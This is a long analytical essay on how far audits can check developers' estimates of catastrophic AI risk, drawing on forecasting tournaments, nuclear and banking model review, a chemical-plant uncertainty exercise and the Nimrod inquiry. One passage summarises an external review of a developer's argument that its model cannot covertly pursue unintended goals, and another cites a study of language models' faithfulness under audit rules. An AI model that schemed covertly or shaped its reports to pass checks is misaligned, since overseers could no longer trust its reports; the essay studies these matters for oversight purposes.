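A smaller project found a much wider gap. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The gap shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how far apart experts usually are, because the organisers chose these people for their disagreement.

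Suppose a regulator receives two analyses of the same risk, one estimating 20% and the other 0.12%, and reviewers give both 90 out of 100. At least one estimate must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, because even if the true figure is about 1.5%, one estimate is 13 times too high and the other 13 times too low. A grade of 90 therefore can't mean that an estimate is roughly right.

If the two analyses both set out their evidence, answer objections and get their sums right, any difference in their grades may depend on which conclusion the reviewers already found plausible. The ten-month experiment guarded against this by hiding each writer's probability from the reviewers. That is harder with a long risk analysis, because reviewers can roughly guess the probability from the argument.

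Perhaps one side in these debates reasoned worse, and a good reviewer could tell. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A reviewer can notice when an analyst hasn't heard of an important argument and mark the analysis down for it. But concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about a risk are more likely to read about it. And in the tournament, each side had months to hear the other's arguments.

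The tournament's debates had flaws. In comments on the results, some participants recalled that the written exchanges were slow, and one thought many of the notes looked hasty. One commenter noted that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Longer conversations might have narrowed the gap, but a developer and its auditor would also have limited time, and much more at stake.

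People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from people's general views of how fragile the world is. A reviewer who reads only the AI analysis sees the evidence and the arguments, but may not see this underlying assumption, even if it strongly affects the estimate.

The format of the question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect. Even so, two developers could give their experts the same evidence, ask for estimates in different formats, and get very different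 numbers. Reviewers who graded only the reasoning might not notice.

### From short questions to rare catastrophes

Since nobody can score the long-range forecasts, researchers want to know whether people who do well on short-range questions can be trusted on long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) examines this using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. More importantly, participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how high their estimates of long-run risk were.

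Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions. The participants were all quite good, which makes differences in skill hard to detect, and there were only 38 questions. But past accuracy was by far the best predictor in the table above, and here it didn't indicate which side was right. Weaker signs, such as a well-written justification, seem unlikely to do better.

The results also show why a habit of mind, such as expecting rapid progress, can look good on some questions and bad on others. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. But both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off.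 Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

One explanation is that the specialists expected faster technological change in general, which made their estimates more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A reviewer who had learned from climate questions to reward caution in predicting technological change would have given the wrong advice about AI.

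Comparison classes carry the same risk. In the earlier tournaments, the best forecasters wrote more about the past and less about the future, which suits a world where most things stay the same. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Such a rule would miss an unprecedented catastrophe. There is some evidence on the other side, since Atanasov and colleagues found that small revisions were associated with accuracy whether or not the status quo held, but the changes they studied were ordinary political events.

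The studies in the table also tested very little of the skill that a catastrophic risk estimate requires. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, which barely separate small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores only 0.0008 worse than one of 0.1%, whereas the predicted scores of forecasters who made unusually large revisions and those who made unusually small ones differed by 0.06. A grade could therefore predict Brier scores well and still not identify the analyst who can tell 2% from 0.1%.

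People may also reason differently when they know nobody will check their forecasts. In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that those most convinced of AI's dangers made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about long-run AI risk. The researchers think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are at less risk of embarrassment. If so, grades that predict analysts' accuracy on questions with a deadline could fail to do so for the same analysts on questions without one.

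Another set of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, and the results should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from others in their views on long-run risk. But most participants thought an existential catastrophe before 2030 was very unlikely, so if none occurs, both the worried and the sceptical participants will have been right about that.

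## What an audit of a risk analysis examines, and what it can miss

Grades for written reasoning are a weak guide to accuracy, but an auditor with enough time and access can also check each part of a risk analysis against something outside it, such as a server log, a test result or a second calculation.

Suppose the developer that believes in a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 reached its figure as follows. It expects 10 serious attempts a year to misuse its model, for example to build a weapon. For each attempt, it puts the probability at 0.1 that the model can give decisive help, 0.1 that the safeguards fail to block that help, 0.1 that the attempt then succeeds, and 0.1 that the harm is catastrophic. Multiplying gives

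10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

A real analysis would be much longer but would have the same kinds of parts. Modest changes to the inputs multiply, so halving all five gives an estimate of 1 in 32,000.

### Which scenarios the analysis includes

The calculation covers only people who misuse the model through the developer's own service. It omits thieves who copy the model and remove its safeguards, and cases where the model does serious damage without anyone asking it to. An auditor could check the five inputs for months without discovering these omissions. If the omitted scenarios have a combined probability of 1 in 500 a year, the total annual risk is about 3 in 1,000.

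The auditor can check whether the developer considered the harms in published taxonomies and the incidents that other companies have reported. The auditor has to use judgment to decide whether the resulting list is long enough. It would be a serious fault if the analysis later omitted, without explanation, a scenario that the developer's own testers had raised.

Some developers may have no systematic list of misuse scenarios for an auditor to examine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations don't make such a list.

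*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a way to build such a list. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in nuclear power, aerospace and similar industries, engineers estimate how likely each harmful sequence of events is and how bad its consequences would be. In the version for AI, assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of particular fields, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. This makes some omissions visible. If a model has extensive knowledge of chemistry and the analysis doesn't cover chemistry, the developer has to explain why. But if a danger is missing from the taxonomy itself, the analysis has no visible gap for an auditor to notice.

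The auditor also has to settle what terms such as "serious attempt" and "catastrophic" mean before looking at any results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false alarms and suggested that it discriminated against Black defendants. The program's developer replied that it was fair by another definition, equal calibration across groups. Both sides were analysing the same system but defined fairness differently, so more accurate calculations would not have settled the dispute.

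### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For instance, the probability of success has to apply to people who got past the safeguards, who are probably more capable than the average attacker.

Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled group, for which each of the four probabilities is 0.55, and the rest come from amateurs, for whom each is 0.05. The average for every step is still 0.1, so each input looks right on its own. But the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe is now

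0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0092,

which is about 92 times the 0.0001 that the developer calculated. With 10 attempts a year, the yearly risk is about 1 in 11.

An auditor can check whether the developer wrote down what each probability assumes, and whether its testers resembled a skilled group. Estimates of how strongly the steps depend on each other are mostly guesswork, because nobody has a collection of past catastrophes to measure this from. A developer that multiplies the average probabilities of four steps without mentioning that the steps may be dependent has made a serious error, even if every average is correct.

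The structure of the calculation can also be wrong if it ignores that an attacker can try again after being stopped. If the safeguards have a 0.1 chance of failing on a single try, and an attacker makes ten independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The yearly risk then rises to about 1 in 150. An auditor can catch this error by asking whether the testers counted tries or attackers.

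It is harder to settle whether four steps are the right description. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, engineers can break a power grid into transformers, breakers and lines, then combine the failure rates of the parts. Modern AI models don't divide as neatly, and they may fail in ways the diagram omits. An auditor can ask the developer to justify its diagram, but has no finished blueprint to compare it with.

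### Where the inputs come from

The figure of 10 attempts a year should come from the developer's records, and an auditor can recount the attempts listed there. But the records contain only the attempts that somebody noticed. If monitoring catches half of all attempts, the true number is 20, and the auditor would need independent evidence about what monitoring misses.

The safeguards figure might come from a test in which 10 out of 100 attacks got through. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, even if the test attacks resembled real ones. The analysis would have a serious fault if the test used last year's model, or stricter safeguards than customers now encounter. An auditor with the test records can find either fault in an afternoon.

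What an audit can check depends largely on the auditor's access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside auditors typically see less of a system than the company's own teams do. They may assess its documentation and testing procedures and run some tests under controlled conditions. An auditor restricted to documents can confirm that the report matches the test results, but not that someone else repeating the tests would get the same results.

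The last two probabilities, that an attempt succeeds and that the harm is catastrophic, would probably come from experts. An auditor can check who they were, what the developer asked them, and whether they answered separately before hearing each other's views. The auditor can also check how the developer combined the answers, because the method can change the result considerably. If three experts say 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the median is 0.1, the average is 0.20 and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.08. All three methods have respectable defenders, but leaving out the expert who said 0.5 without disclosing it would be a serious fault.

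None of this shows that 0.1 is right. A careful interview with a well-qualified expert can produce a number that is wrong by a factor of ten, and the interview notes will look the same as if the number were correct.

### Arithmetic, uncertainty and the paper trail

Arithmetic is the easiest part to audit, because anyone with the inputs can repeat the calculation. The mistakes can still be large. A developer that enters a monthly count of attempts as a yearly one understates the risk by a factor of 12.

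A regulator needs a range as well as the estimate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose each of the five inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the result is uncertain by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of √5, or 4.7. The plausible range is then about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 210. If all the errors point in the same direction, perhaps because the same optimistic team chose every input, the range is 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 31. An auditor can verify that the developer gave a range for each input and carried it through to the result, but the width of the ranges and the chance that the errors share a cause are matters of judgment.

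The auditor can do most of these checks only if the developer wrote down what it did. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning for each risk, then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving a precise probability. A report card combines the estimates, and further documents explain the reasons for them. For the safeguards figure in the example, the record might include the test results, the version of the model, the assumption that real attackers resemble the testers, and the reason for choosing 0.1 over 0.2. An auditor could then disagree with one assumption and work out how changing it would affect the estimate.

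This is a sensible design for a record, but assessors who fill it in won't necessarily reach accurate estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety.

A risk analysis needs an argument that connects its evidence to its estimate. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* covers the documents used to argue that a British military aircraft is safe enough to fly. The authority, which regulates British military aviation, found that these documents too often became stores of evidence with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. A developer could similarly attach forty test reports to its analysis without showing how any of them leads to its estimate of 0.1. An auditor should treat this as a serious fault, however impressive the reports are.

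### How nuclear engineers and banks check their models

Two established practices resemble an audit of this kind, and both use results that the developer doesn't have.

In the United States, owners of nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessments to support some of their requests to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes how an owner can show that an assessment is good enough. Peer review is a central part of this process. Reviewers who did not work on the assessment compare it with a published engineering standard, covering the events that could start an accident, the sequences that might follow, human errors, equipment data and the final calculation. The owner must then fix each shortcoming they report or show that it is unimportant for the decision.

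The standard expects engineers to take account of the plant's own operating experience where they can. Pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to provide useful data, but core damage, the main outcome being assessed, is too rare. A hundred reactors, each with a yearly core damage probability of 1 in 100,000, would together average about one case every thousand years. Nuclear reviewers therefore check many of the assessment's inputs against results but have to trust the structure that combines them.

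This is probably the closest precedent for auditing a developer, since it deals with a very rare event that engineers have broken into more common ones. But the comparison makes the developer's analysis look better supported than it is. Of the five inputs in the example, only the number of attempts and perhaps the performance of the safeguards have anything like a maintenance record.

Banks make more use of results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. A bank that validates a model examines its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. It also compares the model's outputs with what happened and keeps monitoring the model in case conditions change. If a bank predicts that 2% of a group of loans will default and 6% do, it has a reason to adjust or rebuild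 the model, even if the theory behind it is elegant.

The guidance recommends this comparison for evaluating expert judgment in models that rely heavily on it. Nobody can make this comparison for the developer's last two probabilities. An audit limited to conceptual soundness would omit a part of validation that banks consider important even for ordinary loans.

Another idea in the guidance, "effective challenge", transfers more easily. Reviewers need expertise, independence, and enough standing to get things changed. An auditor who finds the error about skilled attackers but can only mention it in an appendix has provided a weak challenge.

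The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It won't criticise a bank merely for failing to comply, though it can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, which is new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so the developer's five-number multiplication wouldn't count as a model.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

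An auditor who reads one risk analysis can't see how much it would have differed if another competent team had written it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has helped run exercises that measure this by having several teams analyse the same installation. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on one of these exercises, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

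Seven teams from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university analysed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, in tanks of up to 15,000 tonnes. They received the same documents and could visit the site once and question the staff. Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 agreed accidents would happen. The seventh counted the independent barriers that would have to fail before each accident.

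The estimates differed enormously, partly because the teams made different assumptions about basic facts. For one pipe, one team analysed a 10-metre section while others analysed 900 metres, and assumptions about its use ranged from a few hours a year to all the time. The organisers then had every team recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after this change.

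| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Major leak from the 8-inch supply pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The top two rows are encouraging for auditors because much of the disagreement came from facts that anyone could check by measuring or by reading a logbook, and it shrank greatly once the teams agreed on them. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly between tenfold and a hundredfold, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception. That description is a little generous, since the ship's arm and the truck's tank are also well outside this range. Disagreement about the truck's tank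 grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between the two rounds, and Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain why.

One team considered four possible causes of the unloading arm accident: the arm could break, the truck could move unintentionally, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect it badly. General failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed how likely the other three were, and those guesses largely determined its result. If this team's estimate is excluded, the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest.

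The team's estimate may have been exceptionally pessimistic, as Lauridsen and colleagues call it, but trucks do sometimes move when they shouldn't. An auditor who preferred inputs with a published source would have marked down the team that considered more ways for the accident to happen, and a team that expected such an auditor might have left those causes out. That preference could do a lot of damage in analyses of catastrophic risks from AI, where published failure rates hardly exist.

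Agreement on the data wouldn't have been enough. Some teams picked different numbers from the same database because they disagreed about which entry was most relevant. The teams also meant different things by the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the entire contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break.

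For the rupture of a pressurised tank in unfavourable weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could start to kill people ranged from 570 metres to 3,800 metres. A town planner would have drawn a very different safety zone depending on which team did the analysis.

Nobody knows the true accident rates, so the exercise can't show which team was best. But if two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 120 or more. The teams also seem to have been not very good at recognising this kind of uncertainty. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between the teams.

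All seven ammonia teams identified the most important hazards, and those that estimated frequencies largely agreed about which accidents were most and least likely. A risk analysis may therefore be a decent guide to which safeguard to improve first, even when its probabilities are unreliable. Such a guide is more useful to a developer than to a regulator who has to act on the probabilities themselves.

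Some of the disagreement may reflect the teams' limited access to the plant, and an AI developer's analysts know their own systems better than those teams knew the plant. But engineers have stored ammonia for a long time and have handbooks of failure rates, so it would be surprising if independent teams agreed more closely about AI risks.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the safety case was produced.

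The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the failure. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard as H73, but it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team and QinetiQ signed it off, although QinetiQ hadn't read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

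The details of the Nimrod case point to a narrower conclusion than the common claim that it proves safety paperwork is worthless. The fatal hazard was on the list, and anyone who had counted the unfinished entries would have found it among them. A competent audit is good at finding this kind of fault. The error in the later rating was harder to find, because an auditor would have needed to understand the aircraft to see it.

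The reason nobody looked matters more. Years without an accident make a review seem like a formality. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose models have been in use for a few years without a catastrophe may assume the same, based on much less experience.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He found the same complaint in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector had said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. "Process" here means only whether people followed the procedure. An audit of methods and inputs is supposed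 to examine the substance, but that takes more skill than checking signatures, so auditors can easily end up checking only whether the procedure was followed.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft to take a major part in writing them. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. An auditor of an AI developer could follow this advice by talking to the staff who handle misuse reports, because they may know about failures that the risk analysts never heard about.

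His preference for short documents conflicts somewhat with the detailed records that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. Auditors need detail to trace a number to its source, but an alarming entry is easier to overlook in a long document. One solution is to keep the detailed records and also require a brief report that gives the main argument and every unresolved hazard. The Military Aviation Authority similarly distinguishes the safety case, which contains all the evidence, from a concise report on it.

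Nimrod is a single case, and it became famous because it went wrong. We can't use it to estimate how often reviewers catch a fatal hazard in time, because nobody holds an inquiry when the aircraft lands safely.

### Errors and omissions

An audit works best on faults that a careful reader can see in the written analysis, such as a wrong sum, a missing source, a test of the wrong model or an unfinished hazard analysis. Many of these faults are also large, like the mismatched pipe lengths in the ammonia exercise.

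Assumptions about dependence are harder to detect, because the developer may never have stated that the steps are independent and the auditor has to notice the omission. Experienced auditors can learn to check for independence whenever a developer multiplies probabilities. An expert's poor judgment is harder still to detect, since the auditor can examine how the developer obtained the expert's estimate but has nothing to compare it with.

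Omitted scenarios are the hardest flaw for an audit to catch, because a complete analysis of nine scenarios looks the same whether nine or twelve exist. Reading it more carefully doesn't help much. An auditor who spends a month using the developer's framing may even become less likely to think of a tenth scenario.

The auditor can partly remedy this by writing an independent list of scenarios before opening the developer's. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer and the auditor each list 20 scenarios, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditor found half of the developer's scenarios, so if the auditor found about half of all scenarios, there are about 40 in total. The two lists contain 30 between them, so both missed about 10.

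The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption is likely to be true. People who work on AI risk read many of the same papers, so their lists will overlap heavily, and the calculation will give a low estimate of how many scenarios are missing. The scenarios that are hardest to imagine are also the most likely to be absent from both lists.

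## Why passing an audit does not make the number honest

A risk analysis can pass an audit and still end in a number the developer doesn't believe. Premise 5 in the case for auditing, that developers who expect to be graded will report the number they believe, therefore needs its own defence. Developers have a reason to prefer a low number. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, they have to decide when their own systems are too risky to release while competing on capabilities, speed and market position. An independent auditor can judge the analysis without that conflict of interest, but the developer still writes it.

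### Rewards that depend on belief and rewards that don't

Under the Brier score, a developer that believes the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p expects to lose 2(r − p)² by reporting r instead, so its best report is p. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, notes that proper scoring rules need the true outcome as an input.

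A process score has no such input. The auditor sees a file d, containing the analysis, the evidence and the estimate r, and gives it a grade A(d). A low estimate may also be worth something to the developer, such as permission to release a model. If that value is V(r), the developer's total reward is

A(d) + V(r),

and p doesn't appear in it. Two developers with the same evidence therefore have the same best report, even if one believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 32,000. If both submit the same analysis with an estimate of 1 in 32,000, they get the same grade, although only one of them is honest.

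A developer's logs and test results limit what it can claim, because the auditor can check the estimate against them. But the developer's belief also depends on judgments that this evidence doesn't settle, and the grade can't reward the developer for reporting those judgments honestly.

A scoring rule that is proper for someone who cares only about the average reward may not be proper for someone who dislikes risk, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains. For a catastrophe, the Brier score's incentive to be honest was only about two millionths of a point a year. Replacing the score with an audit therefore loses almost nothing, but the audit doesn't give the forecaster a reason to be honest either.

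Lehmann (2024) argues in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper score still rewards honesty when someone is unlikely to check the forecast, but not when the event itself would prevent payment. For example, a researcher could be paid for accurate forecasts about ten studies even if only one of them may ever be repeated. An employee forecasting whether the firm will go bankrupt before payday has no incentive to be honest, because a bankrupt firm would not pay. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

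Lehmann also reviews more than 25 ways to reward honesty without observing the truth, and finds the evidence for them limited and generally weak. The simplest pays people for giving the same answer as each other. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture then does better to write "lynx", since others will probably write that. This scheme would give a developer a reason to leave out what it alone knows about its model, which is what a regulator most wants to hear.

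Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a report that is scored with a proper scoring rule and also determines whether its author gets approval. The prospect of approval leads the author to report something other than what they believe, but the regulator can sometimes correct for this. It works out how far an applicant exactly on the borderline would be willing to exaggerate, then requires a report at least that favourable. It therefore approves the same applicants as it would if everyone reported honestly.

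Scoring risk estimates encourages honesty only if the penalty for inaccuracy is large enough compared with the value of approval. Suppose the regulator wants to approve developers that believe their yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, a borderline developer that reports zero risk expects to lose only 2 × 0.0001², or 0.00000002 of a point, more than if it reported honestly. If approval is worth $1 billion, each point would have to cost $50 quadrillion to offset that gain, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. The logarithmic score avoids this problem in theory, because a developer that reports zero risk faces an infinite penalty if a catastrophe happens, but it would owe the penalty only afterward. An audit alone imposes no penalty for inaccuracy that could offset the value of approval.

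### Choosing within the defensible range

The developer in the example multiplies 10 attempts a year by four probabilities of 0.1. Suppose the evidence is too weak for a competent auditor to reject half or double the central value for any of these five inputs. The table shows how the estimate changes as the developer changes more of them.

| Inputs changed | Estimate if halved | Estimate if doubled |
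|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 63 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 31 |

An auditor who checks the inputs one at a time would have to accept every estimate in the table, so a developer that wants a low figure can report 1 in 32,000 without a detectable error. If it only needs to reach a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it can lower each input by just 37%, for example from 0.1 to 0.063.

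A better auditor would consider the inputs together. If their errors are unrelated, it is unlikely that all five inputs belong at the bottom of their ranges, and the combined range from the previous section goes no lower than about 1 in 4,700. The auditor could therefore reject 1 in 32,000, and even 1 in 10,000. But the auditor would need independent central values and would have to know that the errors are unrelated. The developer can reply that a single fact, such as most of its attackers being amateurs, explains several low inputs at once.

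A regulator that expects everyone to report the bottom of the range could multiply every estimate by 32. This would correct the figure from a developer that believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 32,000. It would also turn an honest report of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 31, so honest developers would soon learn to report the bottom too. The regulator then could not recognise a developer whose risk really is 1 in 32,000.

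A biased estimate can pass an audit without anyone having lied. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning, since the developer may be trying to demonstrate that its system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. An analyst who makes five close judgment calls in the same direction may sincerely believe that each one is right.

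Some developers will report what they believe even when doing so hurts their interests. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* extends the standard economic theory of incentives to include people's reluctance to lie, and suggests that incentive contracts could weaken this reluctance if people take them as a sign of distrust. An audit can benefit from a developer's honesty, but readers can't tell from the grade which developers are honest.

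### What banks did with approved models

Banks have faced a similar temptation. From 2007, new rules let large German banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against a loan. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For a while, two banks could lend to the same firm while only one bank's risk estimate affected how much capital it had to hold.

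Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that, for the same firm in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the bank's capital than where it didn't. Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the loans weren't safer. The underreporting was worse at banks that were short of capital, and the mismatch between capital and losses was worse where the rules gave banks more discretion.

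Estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have simply changed their old figures. The underestimation was greater for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the models performed worse because the reform changed the banks' incentives. An auditor looking for altered numbers could easily have missed this problem.

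If a developer lowered each of its five inputs by 25%, about as much as the banks did, its estimate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 4,200. The banks also knew that their borrowers' defaults would soon provide a check on their estimates.

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls this a "hidden model" problem, in which a bank privately knows which of several plausible models is right but can report a more favourable one. In theory, a regulator can get banks to report honestly by penalising those whose losses would have been very unlikely under the model they reported. This fails when the models differ only about extreme losses, because a bank that suffers those losses has already defaulted and can't pay the penalty.

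One of Colliard's solutions is to promise to rescue failing banks only if they had reported high risks. No regulator could make a comparable promise about a global catastrophe. Another solution, for when penalties aren't available, is to make capital requirements depend less on what the bank reports, and this one does apply to developers. If a regulator approves everything below 1 in 10,000 and nothing above it, a small change in one input can decide whether a product is approved. Requiring strong safeguards whatever the estimate would reduce the incentive to make such changes, although developers with safer models would then have to pay for safeguards they didn't need.

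### Taking choices away from the developer

Fixing the inputs before calculating the total would stop a developer from changing them after seeing a total it dislikes. But an analyst already knows that lower inputs produce a lower total, and can favor low inputs from the start.

A rule is harder to get around if the developer and auditor agree on it before the evidence exists. For example, they might decide, before anyone tests the safeguards, to use the upper end of the plausible range for the failure rate. If 10 out of 100 attacks then get through, the input to the risk estimate is about 0.18, and the developer can't argue for 0.05. This keeps the developer from interpreting the results selectively, but the developer could still design an easy test, and no such rule exists for an expert's guess.

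The auditor could choose the inputs instead. The developer then couldn't choose five low ones, but the estimate would come from someone who knows less about the system and still depends on the developer for much of the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows both the benefit and the limitation. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

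The company had argued that such harm would require, among other things, the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers worked out their own routes to harm, looked for counterexamples, and found cases in which a single accepted change had done great damage without stealth, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. That update was an accident, not sabotage, but it still casts doubt on the company's assumption. The reviewers had no access to unpublished safety documents, so they couldn't tell whether the company had considered such cases privately.

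An auditor with less time might recheck only some of the inputs, and how the auditor chooses them matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a language model reports how much various factors influenced its answer and a checker tests this by changing the factors. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate reports if the tests are chosen independently of what the model reported, but otherwise it isn't enough by itself. By the same logic, an auditor who rechecks only the inputs that a developer calls uncertain gives the developer a reason to sound certain about the ones it has lowered. Choosing the inputs at random would remove that reason.

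A regulator could also require the full range instead of a single number. The developer could then no longer present 1 in 32,000 as if the evidence supported that figure in particular, because 1 in 31 would appear beside it. But the developer still chooses how wide to make the range. If the regulator acts on the upper end, the developer can argue that no input could be more than 1.2 times its central value, which lowers the top of the range from 1 in 31 to about 1 in 400.

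Scoring estimates against outcomes wouldn't make them honest either, even if outcomes arrived every week. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for forecasters who report imprecise probabilities, unless they get further information from the person who will use the forecast. Without that information, a rule that never rewards dishonesty would have to give every forecast the same score.

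### Looking for what the developer believes

Comparing the file with internal messages and decisions is the most direct way to catch a company that tells its regulator 1 in 32,000 and its board 1 in 1,000. Decisions, such as the interest rates that the German banks charged, can be better evidence than messages because money is at stake. If a developer reports a negligible risk of theft but spends heavily on guarding its model, the auditor should ask why, though the spending may be the reason the risk is negligible. But staff who know that an auditor will read their messages may stop writing down their doubts. The comparison also won't help if the analysts have convinced themselves that the reported number is right.

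Protecting dissenters could reveal some unwritten doubts. Levitt and Snyder (1997) observe that when a manager cancels even an ordinary project because of a warning, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Protection therefore has to cover anyone who raises a concern in good faith, whether or not events ever prove them right. Such protection can reveal evidence that managers have suppressed, but not a mistake that everyone at the company shares.

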